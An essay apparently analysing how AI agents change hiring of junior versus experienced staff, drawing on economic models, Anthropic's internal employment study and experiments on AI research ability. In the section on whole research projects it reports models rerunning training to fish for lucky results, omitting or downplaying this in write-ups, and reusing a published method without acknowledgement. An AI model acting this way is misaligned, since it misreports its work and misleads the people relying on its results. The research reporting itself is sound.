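Each person can solve some fraction z of the problems that come up. Answering a question takes up h of a senior's time, measured against the time a junior spends on a problem. If the juniors can solve a fraction z by themselves, each of them asks about the remaining 1 − z, so one senior has time for n juniors:

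n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

For example, if juniors solve 60% of problems and a question takes a quarter as long as a problem, one senior can support ten juniors. If the senior can solve 95% of problems, this team would solve 9.5 problems in the time the senior would solve 0.95 alone.

If AI agents that also solve 60% of problems replace the juniors, the team still produces 9.5. Ide and Talamàs assume that agents are plentiful, so the price of each agent settles at the 0.6 it could produce alone. The ten agents cost 6, which leaves 3.5 for the senior. A senior who can solve 96% of problems earns 3.6, so one extra percentage point of knowledge is worth ten times what it would be worth to somebody working alone. This is probably the best formal version of Clark's remark about the returns on intuition.

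Under the same formula, better AI can also lower a senior's income. If the agents improve enough to solve 80% of problems, the 95% senior can supervise twenty of them. Together they produce 19, and the agents cost 16, which leaves the senior 3. Each extra point of knowledge is worth twice as much as before, but the senior earns less because the agents now solve more of the problems that used to need a senior. Only somebody who can solve every problem keeps the same income, 4, as AI improves.

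Who gains from the arrival of AI depends on what it can do:

| Type of AI | People with the least knowledge | People with the most knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone, at the level of a junior | Lose if it is weak, gain if it is good enough | Gain |
| Works alone, at the level of a senior | Gain | Gain |
| Can only give advice | Gain more than from AI that also works alone | May gain or lose |

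A person whose knowledge matches that of an AI working alone always loses, since the two are perfect substitutes. When the AI is at a junior's level, some of the better juniors move up into the senior role. Those who remain juniors compete with AI agents and also get worse help, because the best seniors now supervise AI. Ide and Talamàs compare this with research by Beane and Anthony on investment banks, where junior analysts have become more distant from senior partners as AI takes over work they used to share.

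Once AI reaches a senior's level, its cheap advice helps people who know little, while many of the seniors it can match are worse off. A lab or software company with such an AI might prefer beginners on lower salaries to people with ten years' experience.

The model assumes that there is more work than people and agents together can do, so it is little help in predicting unemployment. Ide and Talamàs also consider the opposite case, in which everyone less knowledgeable than the AI ends up without work. The model also assumes that people's knowledge is fixed, so it leaves out whatever juniors would have learned by doing the work.

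Ide and Talamàs give GitHub Copilot as an example of AI that only advises. In their model, such a tool should help juniors most, yet in the natural experiment Copilot cut hiring of junior software engineers by around 40%. This could perhaps still fit the model if Copilot mostly let seniors write the routine code themselves, rather than advising juniors. Raymond and Dillon think this may have happened.

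### Hard tasks and easy tasks

Another approach is to look at whether automation removes the difficult or the simple parts of an occupation. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, start with two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost simple tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost the harder tasks, such as checking stock against specifications, and kept counting and shelf-stacking.

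| Occupation in the United States | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

(Pay is adjusted for inflation.)

Autor and Thompson explain the difference by who can do the work left after automation. Accounting became harder to enter, so fewer people could do it and they earned more, while inventory work became easier to enter, so more people did it for less money. They found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured the expertise a task needs from its description, counting rare, subject-specific words as signs of expertise.

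Writing a routine function is one of the simpler parts of a professional engineer's job, so automating it should make the profession smaller and better paid. At the same time, AI may be opening software development to more people. A salesperson who wants a small tool, for example, no longer has to write the code, which was the hard part. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson argue more generally that one technology can raise the barriers to elite occupations while opening other work to far more people.

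This framework only partly supports Clark. It explains why experienced engineers might become more valuable, but it predicts that the occupation shrinks as its pay rises, whereas Clark described hiring more of these engineers. The payroll records also show little of the predicted rise in pay. Autor and Thompson concede that accounting clerks may have declined for the simpler reason that firms needed only so much accounting. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand for an occupation's output has an elasticity above one.

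### Beginners gain most in many experiments

Experiments, however, seem to show that AI assistants help less experienced workers more than experienced ones. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reviews a study of customer-support staff in which an assistant raised productivity by 14–15% on average and by 34% for novices. In field experiments with software developers, output rose by 26% on average and by more among recent hires. MIT Sloan reports that these experiments took place at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer, and that less experienced developers were also more likely to adopt the tool. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial in which coding agents lowered experienced developers' productivity by 19%.

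Hosseini and Lichtinger found no measurable shift of senior tasks into junior job postings. Their model allows for this shift, which would make sense if AI closed the gap between beginners and experts. An employer could then hire juniors at half the price and let AI supply the missing experience. They checked by matching 355,013 postings from 1,000 firms to a standard list of tasks. After 2023, AI-exposed tasks became less common in junior postings at firms that had adopted AI, with no similar change in senior postings.

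A junior may take on harder work without the employer rewriting the job posting. But employers do rewrite postings a lot. Wang and colleagues attribute about 40% of the fall in AI-exposed work in postings since mid-2023 to changes within similar jobs, and 52% to firms advertising different jobs. So senior tasks are probably not missing from junior postings just because employers reuse old text, and junior jobs appear to have changed without becoming more senior.

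The experiments also tested assistants, which suggest text or code to a person who then decides how to use it. These assistants most resemble the advice-only AI in Ide and Talamàs's model, which benefits beginners most. The experiments' results may not carry over to agents that do the work themselves.

### Who gets more out of agents?

The largest study of this is *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) by Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript, rated the user's expertise from novice to expert, and judged whether the session had achieved what the user wanted. To count as a verified success, a session also needed hard evidence, such as passing tests.

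| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

These figures compare sessions of the same kind, subject, month and estimated value. A typical prompt from an expert also led to twelve actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, which fits the idea that agents take over implementation and leave planning to people.

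Expertise in the table means knowing the task at hand and has little to do with grade or years of work, so the table does not clearly support hiring seniors. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. Most of the improvement also comes between novice and intermediate, with little more between intermediate and expert. A junior who understands the problem well might therefore get nearly as much from an agent as somebody with fifteen years' experience.

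In sessions that produced code, people outside software reached verified success nearly as often as software workers (29% of sessions compared with 34%), and managers did slightly better than engineers. Knowing how to program seems to matter less than it did, which is bad for graduates whose main qualification is programming.

Claude rated expertise and judged success from the same transcript, so a user may look more expert because the session went well, which could exaggerate the gap. Anthropic checked its ratings against automatic records of what happened in each session, but this can't fully separate expertise from success. The study also can't show whether anyone later used the code.

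Research on Cursor's agent points the same way, though the differences between more and less experienced developers are small. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, written by Schulz for Cursor, summarises work by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago. Companies merged 39% more pull requests after the agent became Cursor's default, and experienced developers wrote more plans before coding and appeared more proficient with agents. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, from the newsletter RDEL, reports that for each standard deviation of extra work experience, developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to send a planning message first and 0.8 points less likely to ask the agent to explain code. Those who planned first also accepted more of the agent's code.

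The evidence is not yet strong enough to conclude that AI assistants favoured beginners and agents favour experts. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, found no study that changed only the generation of the model while keeping developers' experience and the difficulty of the task constant. The studies of assistants and agents differ in their tasks, users and measures of success, and any of these differences could explain the apparent reversal.

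### How juniors can gain more and still lose the work

Even if beginners gain more from AI, employers may hire fewer of them. A junior who works twice as fast needs half the hours for the same work, so unless the firm finds more for juniors to do, their larger gain in speed means a larger cut in the hours it needs from them.

The other reason is that delegation itself takes time. Suppose a task takes a junior 8 hours, plus 1.5 hours of a senior's time to explain it and review the result. At the pay in the earlier example, this costs $660. The senior could do the task alone in 6 hours for $720, so it makes sense to give it to the junior. AI then cuts the junior's time to 3 hours and the senior's to 2.5. The junior has gained more, and now works 2.7 times as fast, compared with 2.4 times for the senior. But delegating the task costs $360, while the senior can finish it alone for $300, because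 explaining and reviewing take as long as they did before. (The example ignores the cost of computing, which would be similar either way.)

The choice reverses again if senior time is scarce. Once an hour of the senior's time is worth more than $180 to the firm, giving the task to the junior is cheaper, even though the senior is paid $120 an hour. An hour may well be worth that much when the senior has ten unread pull requests and a new payment system to design. So a firm that is short of senior engineers has a reason to keep hiring juniors, provided the juniors save seniors more time than they take up.

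## What has happened to hiring inside AI labs?

Anthropic has moved its technical hiring towards experienced people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, reported that juniors made up 27% of the company's new technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. Over the same period, juniors' share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%.

All four researchers work for Anthropic, and three of them also ran the interviews with its client companies. They published the study on 16 October 2026. According to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese-language account from Tencent's technology news service, they used employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars and interviewers' scorecards, and interviewed 17 employees at length. They could apparently define juniors by Anthropic's own pay bands, whereas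 the payroll studies had to rely on age.

The change is much larger than the one Clark described in June, when he said some teams were hiring slightly fewer young people. The new technical jobs are mostly at middle, senior and expert levels, which doesn't look like his barbell either.

### When junior hiring fell

Anthropic's job postings for juniors dropped most steeply after December 2025. In January 2026, managers in the core technical teams began talking about needing fewer juniors, and by April the engineering and research teams were giving lower priority to hiring in the lower bands. One interviewee said that AI's effect on performance engineers, who make software run faster, "basically overnight changed what we were looking for". Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, interprets this as referring to a new model.

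In a staff survey that April, most managers said that AI had led them to look for different skills. Roughly one in three managers of machine-learning staff, and one in five managers of software engineers, said that AI had reduced their hiring. Anthropic's technical hiring was growing at the time, so these managers probably meant that they would have hired more people without AI. The answers don't show at which levels of seniority they reduced hiring.

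Two comparisons within the company suggest that the change had something to do with AI. Juniors still make up about a quarter of hires in non-technical departments. A general preference for experience would probably have reduced their share there too. Across the company, the number of juniors grew more slowly in roles where employees use Claude for more complex work.

A steady junior share can go with fewer jobs overall, which complicates the first comparison. 腾讯科技 reports that Anthropic has kept its administrative staff small with assistant agents, automated approvals and outsourced support requests. One administrative assistant built an agent to manage calendars and sort email, and said the team was past the stage of using Claude to help people in entry-level jobs.

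### Is Anthropic hiring fewer juniors?

The number of juniors Anthropic hires may not have fallen along with their share of technical hires, because the company tripled in size in a year. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) stresses that the published figures are shares, not counts. The table assumes that Anthropic hired 100 technical people, 27 of them juniors, in a typical quarter of early 2025. It shows how many juniors a 9% share would mean now, depending on how much technical hiring has grown.

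| Technical hiring since early 2025 | Technical hires per quarter | Juniors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 27 | 73 |
| Unchanged | 100 | 9 | 91 |
| Doubled | 200 | 18 | 182 |
| Tripled | 300 | 27 | 273 |
| Quadrupled | 400 | 36 | 364 |

The number of junior hires has held steady only if technical hiring has tripled, since 27 ÷ 9 = 3. Anthropic's total headcount has tripled in a year, which gives only a rough lower limit on the growth in hiring, because headcount and hiring can grow at different rates. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that Anthropic has more than 3,500 staff, so it had about 1,170 a year earlier and has since added over 2,300. In the year before that, it can't have added more than its entire staff of 1,170. Ignoring departures, its hiring has therefore at least doubled. If the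 company also tripled in the earlier year, its hiring tripled as well.

Technical hiring has grown more slowly than this because Anthropic has been hiring heavily for sales, finance and recruiting. Technical staff have fallen from 61% of the company to 56%. Juniors' share of technical hires has fallen by two-thirds, but the number hired per quarter would have fallen that far only if technical hiring hadn't grown. That number may have fallen by a third or more, stayed about the same or even risen.

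The number of juniors at Anthropic has almost certainly gone up. If the company had 1,170 employees in early 2025 and 61% were technical, it had about 710 technical staff, of whom 21%, or about 150, were juniors. Today, 56% of its 3,500 employees, or 1,960, are technical, and 14% of those, or about 275, are juniors. If the company was smaller in early 2025, which is likely, the increase was larger. So The Decoder's headline, that Anthropic no longer needs junior engineers, is wrong about both the company's staff and Clark's words. But many of these juniors may have joined before the change in early 2026, and the steep fall in postings suggests that fewer will follow.

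The number of junior hires matters more to a graduate applying to Anthropic, but the junior share of hires is a better measure for Clark's claim that the lab now prefers experienced people. In the table, a company that doubles its technical hiring while its junior share falls to 9% hires a third fewer juniors and two and a half times as many experienced people.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

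Over the same months, agents did a rapidly growing amount of work. Wilmers and colleagues estimated that by August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour worked by Anthropic's employees.

To calculate the ratio, they added up the running time of interactive sessions, in which an employee directs an agent, and left out any wait longer than 30 minutes. They divided the total by headcount times an assumed 40-hour week. The ratio of six means that the average employee's agents ran for 240 hours a week, equivalent to six agents running throughout office hours or about one and a half running day and night. In research teams the ratio was 19, or 760 agent hours per person per week.

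The ratio leaves out agents that run without anyone directing them. With those included, agents' hours first passed employees' hours in March.

The ratio is a crude measure of how much work agents do. If Anthropic's employees work 60 hours a week instead of 40, it falls from six to four. It also excludes only waits of more than 30 minutes, so shorter waits seem to count as agent hours even though the agent is idle. Wilmers and colleagues found that agents spend about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. If that share applied to the six hours, agents would be active for only about 1.2 hours per employee hour. The two figures may not cover the same sessions, so this is a lower bound at best.

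An hour of agent work also isn't equivalent to an hour of human work. In an hour, an agent can write a feature that would take a junior engineer two days, or run the same failing test forty times. The ratio shows how quickly Anthropic has come to rely on agents, but not how many engineers they replace.

### Why people became the bottleneck

Wilmers and colleagues argue that human attention is the bottleneck at Anthropic, limiting how much the company can produce.

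An engineer runs five agents. Each works for five minutes, then needs five minutes of the engineer's attention to check its work and decide what comes next. Attending to all five takes 25 minutes, so each agent is idle for 20 of every 25 minutes, or 80% of the time, while the engineer is constantly busy. A sixth agent would not increase output, because the engineer can handle only twelve requests an hour. To get more done, the engineer would have to spend less time on each request, or the agents would have to work longer before needing attention.

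The volume of text makes this worse. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would take to read everything their agents write in a week, assuming 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the results by department. The table adds the number of words they imply.

| Department | Reading time per person per week | Share of a 40-hour week | Words |
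|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% | 180,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% | 390,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% | 645,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% | 6.4 million |

Nobody needs to read everything a coding agent writes. Much of it is probably intermediate work, and an engineer can often judge the result from the tests and the final change. But somebody has to decide which parts are worth reading, and the agents don't make that easy. One engineer compared them to children, who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as for help with a bleeding finger.

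Anthropic's agents have a poor model of the engineer's situation and so interrupt at the wrong times. Hochstein, an engineer who writes about software failures, considers this a known problem in the study of automation. An automated system works well with people only if it keeps track of what they are doing and what they know, so that it can time its interruptions.

Employees have responded by doing more of what the study calls meta-work, managing agents instead of doing the task themselves. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and to 29% among infrastructure staff. Some employees write specifications for groups of agents or have one agent check another's output. Others give their agents performance reviews or have built an agent to sort requests from their other agents. The number of standing instructions employees had written for agents grew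 from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year.

The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Some of this comes from the company's growth and its heavier hiring in non-technical jobs, but technical staff who don't manage anyone also spend 16% more time in meetings. Wilmers and colleagues think engineers now spend more of their time on strategy, which people prefer to settle by talking.

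The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. An idle agent uses very little computing power, so it costs a company almost nothing, and an engineer may sensibly start five agents before lunch and read the results afterwards. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides independent evidence of a bottleneck. The two Harvard economists studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With agents, the reason was code review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. At the company that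 He and colleagues studied, reviewers under similar pressure commented less. One would expect either response when code arrives faster than people can check it.

A shortage of human attention is not by itself a reason to hire fewer juniors, because a company could hire more people of any kind, and Anthropic has hired thousands. It is a reason only if a junior's attention is worth much less than a senior's, either because a junior would approve mistakes a senior would catch, or because the senior would have to check the junior's decisions as well as the agents' work. Hochstein thinks Anthropic trusts agents with the well-defined tasks it used to give juniors, but doesn't yet trust them to match senior engineers' judgement or to work with as little supervision as seniors do.

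### What Anthropic's hiring managers look for

Wilmers and colleagues also analysed scorecards that interviewers had written since 2024 about thousands of people who now work at Anthropic, using an automatic method to classify each comment by topic. In technical hiring, comments on autonomy and judgement grew the most, while the share about domain expertise (detailed knowledge of a particular technical field) fell. The proportion of assessments that mentioned AI tools rose from about 5% to 15% in technical hiring and from about 7% to 28% in non-technical hiring. For non-technical roles, interviewers also wrote more about understanding customers and commitment to the company's mission, and less about carrying out tasks.

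One hiring manager expected models to stay "jagged", strong in some areas and weak in others, and so wanted people who could move between fields. Hiring specialists is riskier when nobody knows which speciality the next model will be good at.

The decline in juniors therefore doesn't seem to come from a demand for deeper technical knowledge. Rieseberg likewise thought that knowledge of particular frameworks matters less now that Claude has it, and he saw this as an opportunity for juniors. Anthropic as a whole has instead shifted away from juniors, presumably because its managers find judgement and autonomy mostly in experienced people. A 23-year-old who has run a popular open-source project for three years may have plenty of both, but confirming this in an interview takes more effort than reading "ten years at a large company" on a résumé.

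The scorecards may also have changed partly because hiring changed. Interviewers tend to write about judgement when they assess senior engineers and about coding skill when they assess graduates. If a company hires fewer graduates, its average scorecard will contain more about judgement, even if managers still look for the same things at each level. Comparing scorecards for people hired into the same band would separate the two effects. The survey avoids this problem because most managers said directly that AI had changed the skills they wanted, though working at a company where few people dispute the importance of AI may have influenced their answers.

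Anthropic has also increased its ratio of engineers to product managers, who decide what a product should do, and it is now seventeen to one. This is surprising if deciding what to build has become the scarce skill. Hochstein expected demand for product managers to rise. Engineers may be making more of the product decisions themselves, which would fit the emphasis on judgement.

### Did AI cause the change?

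The study's most careful test measures output rather than hiring. Commits per engineer reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. Data scientists ran 3.1 times as many database queries, legal staff handled 3.1 times as many contracts, salespeople closed 1.7 times as many deals and recruiters made 1.4 times as many hires. But Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast, and a product in high demand is easier to sell.

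To separate the effect of the tools from that of the boom, Wilmers and colleagues followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who had not yet done so. They compared each engineer's output with that engineer's usual level, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Commits rose quickly after adoption, and the increase was statistically significant. To check quality, they compared each engineer's agent-written and hand-written code from the same month and part of the codebase. Engineers deleted or reversed about the same share of each within 90 days.

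Wilmers and colleagues warn that "tool adoption is not random". Early adopters may have been the most enthusiastic engineers, or may have been starting a project that suited agents, such as a large migration. Their output might have risen anyway, in which case the comparison overstates the agent's effect. The Copilot study dealt with this problem by using contract dates that no engineer had chosen, but nothing similar existed at Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues also say that more code does not mean a better business. Dominguez trusts the fivefold rise in commits least of all the study's figures, and in Demirer and colleagues' data, commits grew far more than releases did.

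The timing, the managers' answers and the comparison between departments make a reasonably good case for this explanation of the fall in the junior share, but a company in Anthropic's position had other reasons to hire experienced people. Even a perfect estimate of the effect on output wouldn't show why the share fell.

One reason AI labs favor experienced hires is that somebody has to train the juniors. When a company triples in a year, at least two-thirds of its employees have been there for less than a year. The few people who know its systems well are already helping hundreds of experienced newcomers, and graduates need more help for longer. A company that has quickly become a large business also needs people who have run big systems, handled security for millions of users or managed large teams. Anthropic can afford them because its revenue per employee is two to four times that of Google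 and Meta when they were the same age.

Fast growth can't easily explain the timing of the fall in juniors' share of technical hires. Anthropic was already growing quickly in early 2025, when more than a quarter of its technical hires were juniors. Growth also doesn't explain why juniors kept their share in sales and finance, which have grown faster than engineering. AI is probably the main reason for the sudden drop after December 2025, while the demands of growth may account for some of the slower decline before it.

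AI could also have reduced junior hiring by letting non-technical employees do more of their own programming, even if senior engineers delegated nothing to agents. Zhou (2026) reports in *How AI Is Reshaping Work* that Anthropic's non-technical employees used AI for coding twice a month per person in August 2025 and 90 times a month in May 2026. In three or four hours, a salesperson built a business dashboard that would once have taken engineers several days. Small internal tools like this used to make good first projects for juniors. Wilmers and colleagues cite non-technical employees' programming as one reason technical staff have become a smaller share of the company, along with the ordinary growth of business departments.

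Expectations about AI may also have contributed to the decline. In a separate Anthropic survey of 1,334 employees, over half expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their work by 2030, compared with 5% of the American public. A manager who believes this has little reason to hire a graduate who will take two years to become fully useful. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggested that other companies had cut junior hiring in anticipation of better AI, and Anthropic's managers are probably more confident than most about AI's progress. If they are too optimistic, part of the decline is a mistake that the company may later reverse.

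Anthropic also benefits from a report showing a fivefold rise in output and very high revenue per employee, because in October it was preparing to list its shares. But Wilmers and colleagues also published points that are unflattering to the company. They list what Anthropic does for its staff, including wide share ownership, a system to warn of jobs at risk, and moves into new roles, but write that "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires". They add that protecting current employees doesn't help people who were never hired.

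Moving employees into new roles may make it harder for beginners to get hired. In 2026, people who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50% more likely to change department in any given month than in 2025. One team used to write short texts for the company's website, such as the greetings on Claude's home page. In the spring it began using AI to write them, and its members now write prompts and tests for Claude instead. This is good for those employees, but it also means some new jobs go to people already inside the company, so the adjustment falls on those outside it, as it does in the payroll records.

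### Anthropic compared with other employers

Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. This is plausible for software companies that adopt agents as thoroughly. Many of the client companies Anthropic interviewed said the most valuable uses of AI often meant reorganising roles and workplaces around it, as Anthropic has done. But most employers aren't tripling in size, can't pay what Anthropic pays, and don't employ people who build the tools. The findings are also consistent with the July essay on US unemployment by McCrory, one of the study's four researchers, which Fortune covered, because a company of 3,500 people can change completely without affecting national statistics.

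The closest comparison is with other young companies built around AI. Dominguez cites research by Rembrand Koning and Hyunjin Kim, who found that such startups are 25% smaller than others, with entry-level shares about 15% lower and senior shares 20% higher. This is consistent with the trend at Anthropic, where the junior share of technical staff has fallen by a third. But Koning and Kim compare different companies, while Wilmers and colleagues follow Anthropic over time, so the sizes of the two differences aren't comparable. Founders of AI companies may also have preferred small, experienced teams before agents existed.

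Large technology companies were hiring few beginners well before Anthropic changed course. The venture-capital firm SignalFire (2025) reported that new graduates made up 7% of hires in Big Tech and under 6% at startups. Big Tech was hiring 25% fewer new graduates than in 2023 and less than half as many as in 2019.

This makes Anthropic's 9% look less extraordinary. Its juniors include people a few years out of university, so new graduates must be an even smaller part of its technical hiring, but that share is within the range already normal elsewhere. The starting point of 27% in early 2025 also needs explaining, because it was high for a technology company. Much of the fall in junior hiring at Big Tech came before companies had agents that could finish a junior's task, so a low junior share doesn't by itself prove that agents are doing the work.

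"Big Tech" usually includes Google and Meta, which both develop leading AI models. But their model developers are a small part of a large workforce, so a company-wide figure mostly reflects people who work on search, advertising and social media. A research group could be hiring mainly doctoral graduates, who count as juniors at many companies, while the rest of the company had stopped hiring bachelor's graduates, and the company-wide share of junior hires would not show the difference.

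SignalFire's and Anthropic's figures cannot be used as estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta's AI teams. Those labs have agents of similar quality and so have the same incentive to hire fewer beginners, but they differ from Anthropic in size and growth rate, and Google can move thousands of its experienced engineers into AI work. A fair comparison would need the number and share of technical hires at each grade in each lab, before and after December 2025.

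## Is the judgement of senior AI researchers becoming more valuable, and will it stay so?

Anthropic's interviewers write more about candidates' judgement than they used to, and Clark says intuition is now more valuable. In model development, the relevant skill is judging which experiments to run and how to interpret their results, which researchers often call research taste. Agents make this skill more valuable when a lab has more computing power than its staff can use, but less valuable once the agents have good judgement themselves, as they already seem to on problems with a clear score.

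### What directing model development involves

A hypothetical lab wants its next model to be better at long coding tasks. Its researchers have forty ideas, such as a new source of training data or a different way of rewarding partial success. Testing every idea on a full-size model would occupy thousands of chips for months, so the research lead picks twelve to try on small models. After a day, the lead cancels three that aren't working and gives their chips to a fourth.

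One idea raises the small model's score from 61% to 62%. That could be luck, because training the same model twice from different random starting points gives slightly different results. The lead has to decide whether a repeat is worth the computing time. Another idea works well, but the lead has seen similar tricks stop working as models grow. Two of the forty ideas go into the full-size run. If the run goes badly, the lead has to explain why and propose what to train next.

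Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that make up research at a leading AI company and grouped them into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. A research lead mostly decides, designs and analyses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, sorts the agents' text output into these categories. Output in every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. I wouldn't read much into that, because planning would be a small share even if agents did all of it. Deciding to cancel a run takes one sentence, while the code for the run takes thousands of lines.

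### When agents make judgement worth more

If 2% of a lab's experiments lead to an improvement, and a lead with better judgement would raise this to 3%, the better lead produces 10 more successes in 1,000 experiments and 100 more in 10,000. The same judgement is therefore worth ten times as much to the lab when it runs ten times as many experiments.

Clark's remark about returns on intuition makes sense if agents increase the number of experiments like this, which they can do only if the lab was short of labour. The table compares a lab that has a large cluster of chips with one that has a small cluster. In both, the staff could run 1,000 experiments a year without agents and 10,000 with them.

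| | Experiments the staff could run | Experiments the chips could run | Experiments run | Extra successes from better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cluster, no agents | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Large cluster, agents | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Small cluster, no agents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Small cluster, agents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

At the lab with the small cluster, agents don't change what the better lead is worth. They may let the lab dismiss or not replace some of the people who used to run the experiments, which would make the staff more senior on average without making any senior person more productive.

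Real labs have both kinds of work. Some safety research uses models small enough to retrain in half an hour on one chip, so the main limit is the time people take to think of a method, run it and check it. Experiments on the largest models are much more likely to wait for chips. OpenAI describes computing power as a limiting factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, and the computing power OpenAI gave to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the fall. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments ready to run, which suggests that computing power was already scarce.

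OpenAI also reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record that month. We'd expect this if agents had relieved a shortage of labour, but OpenAI had also acquired a lot more computing power, and its figures don't separate the two effects.

The example leaves out two complications. Success rates would probably fall as the number of experiments grows, since a lab tries its best ideas first. Agents also propose experiments as well as running them. A lab with ten candidate experiments for each free slot on its chips gains more from choosing well than a lab with two, even if it can't run more experiments.

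The example also compares the better lead with an ordinary one. As agents learn to choose experiments, the comparison should be with agents working alone:

extra successes = experiments × (success rate with the lead − success rate of agents alone)

If agents alone succeed 2.9% of the time and a lead researcher raises this to 3%, the lead adds 10 successes in 10,000 experiments, the same number as before agents arrived. So the value of senior judgement depends on whether the number of experiments grows faster than the gap between people and models shrinks.

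### Whole research projects

Agents have done badly in the tests most like a research lead's job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment based on a recent paper that introduced a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The technique is used in post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. Epoch asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the paper, to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

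Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its technique slowed training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 gained nothing. Both models reran nearly identical training several times so that chance would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A lead who trusted Fable 5's write-up would have used chips on a useless method.

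GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training, but both fell short of its result. Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the published method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 started to implement the method, which works, but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a looser task. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and credits for chips to answer each one. The papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

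The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. A second run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems.

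A senior researcher might recognise these as the mistakes of a bright first-year student, which roughly fits the division of labour Clark describes. But the evidence is thin, since Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers and Epoch only one technique. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach. The models tested are already old, and METR's assessment *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

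### Choosing between proposals

Success on whole projects depends on more than judgement, so some researchers have tested judgement separately. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They turned the scores into 92 pairs with a clear winner and asked models to pick the winner. Fable 5 did best, at 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

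With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5's score might be due to luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models of the summer at other work. Whatever makes models better at coding doesn't seem to help them on this test.

Before any discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they had talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only strongly held judgements. It reached 77% when the two proposals also had to differ by at least two points on a five-point scale. If experienced people hardly agree about which proposal is better, either most proposals are about equally good or research judgement is less reliable than the people who have it believe, and the difference matters to an employer paying a lot for that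 judgement.

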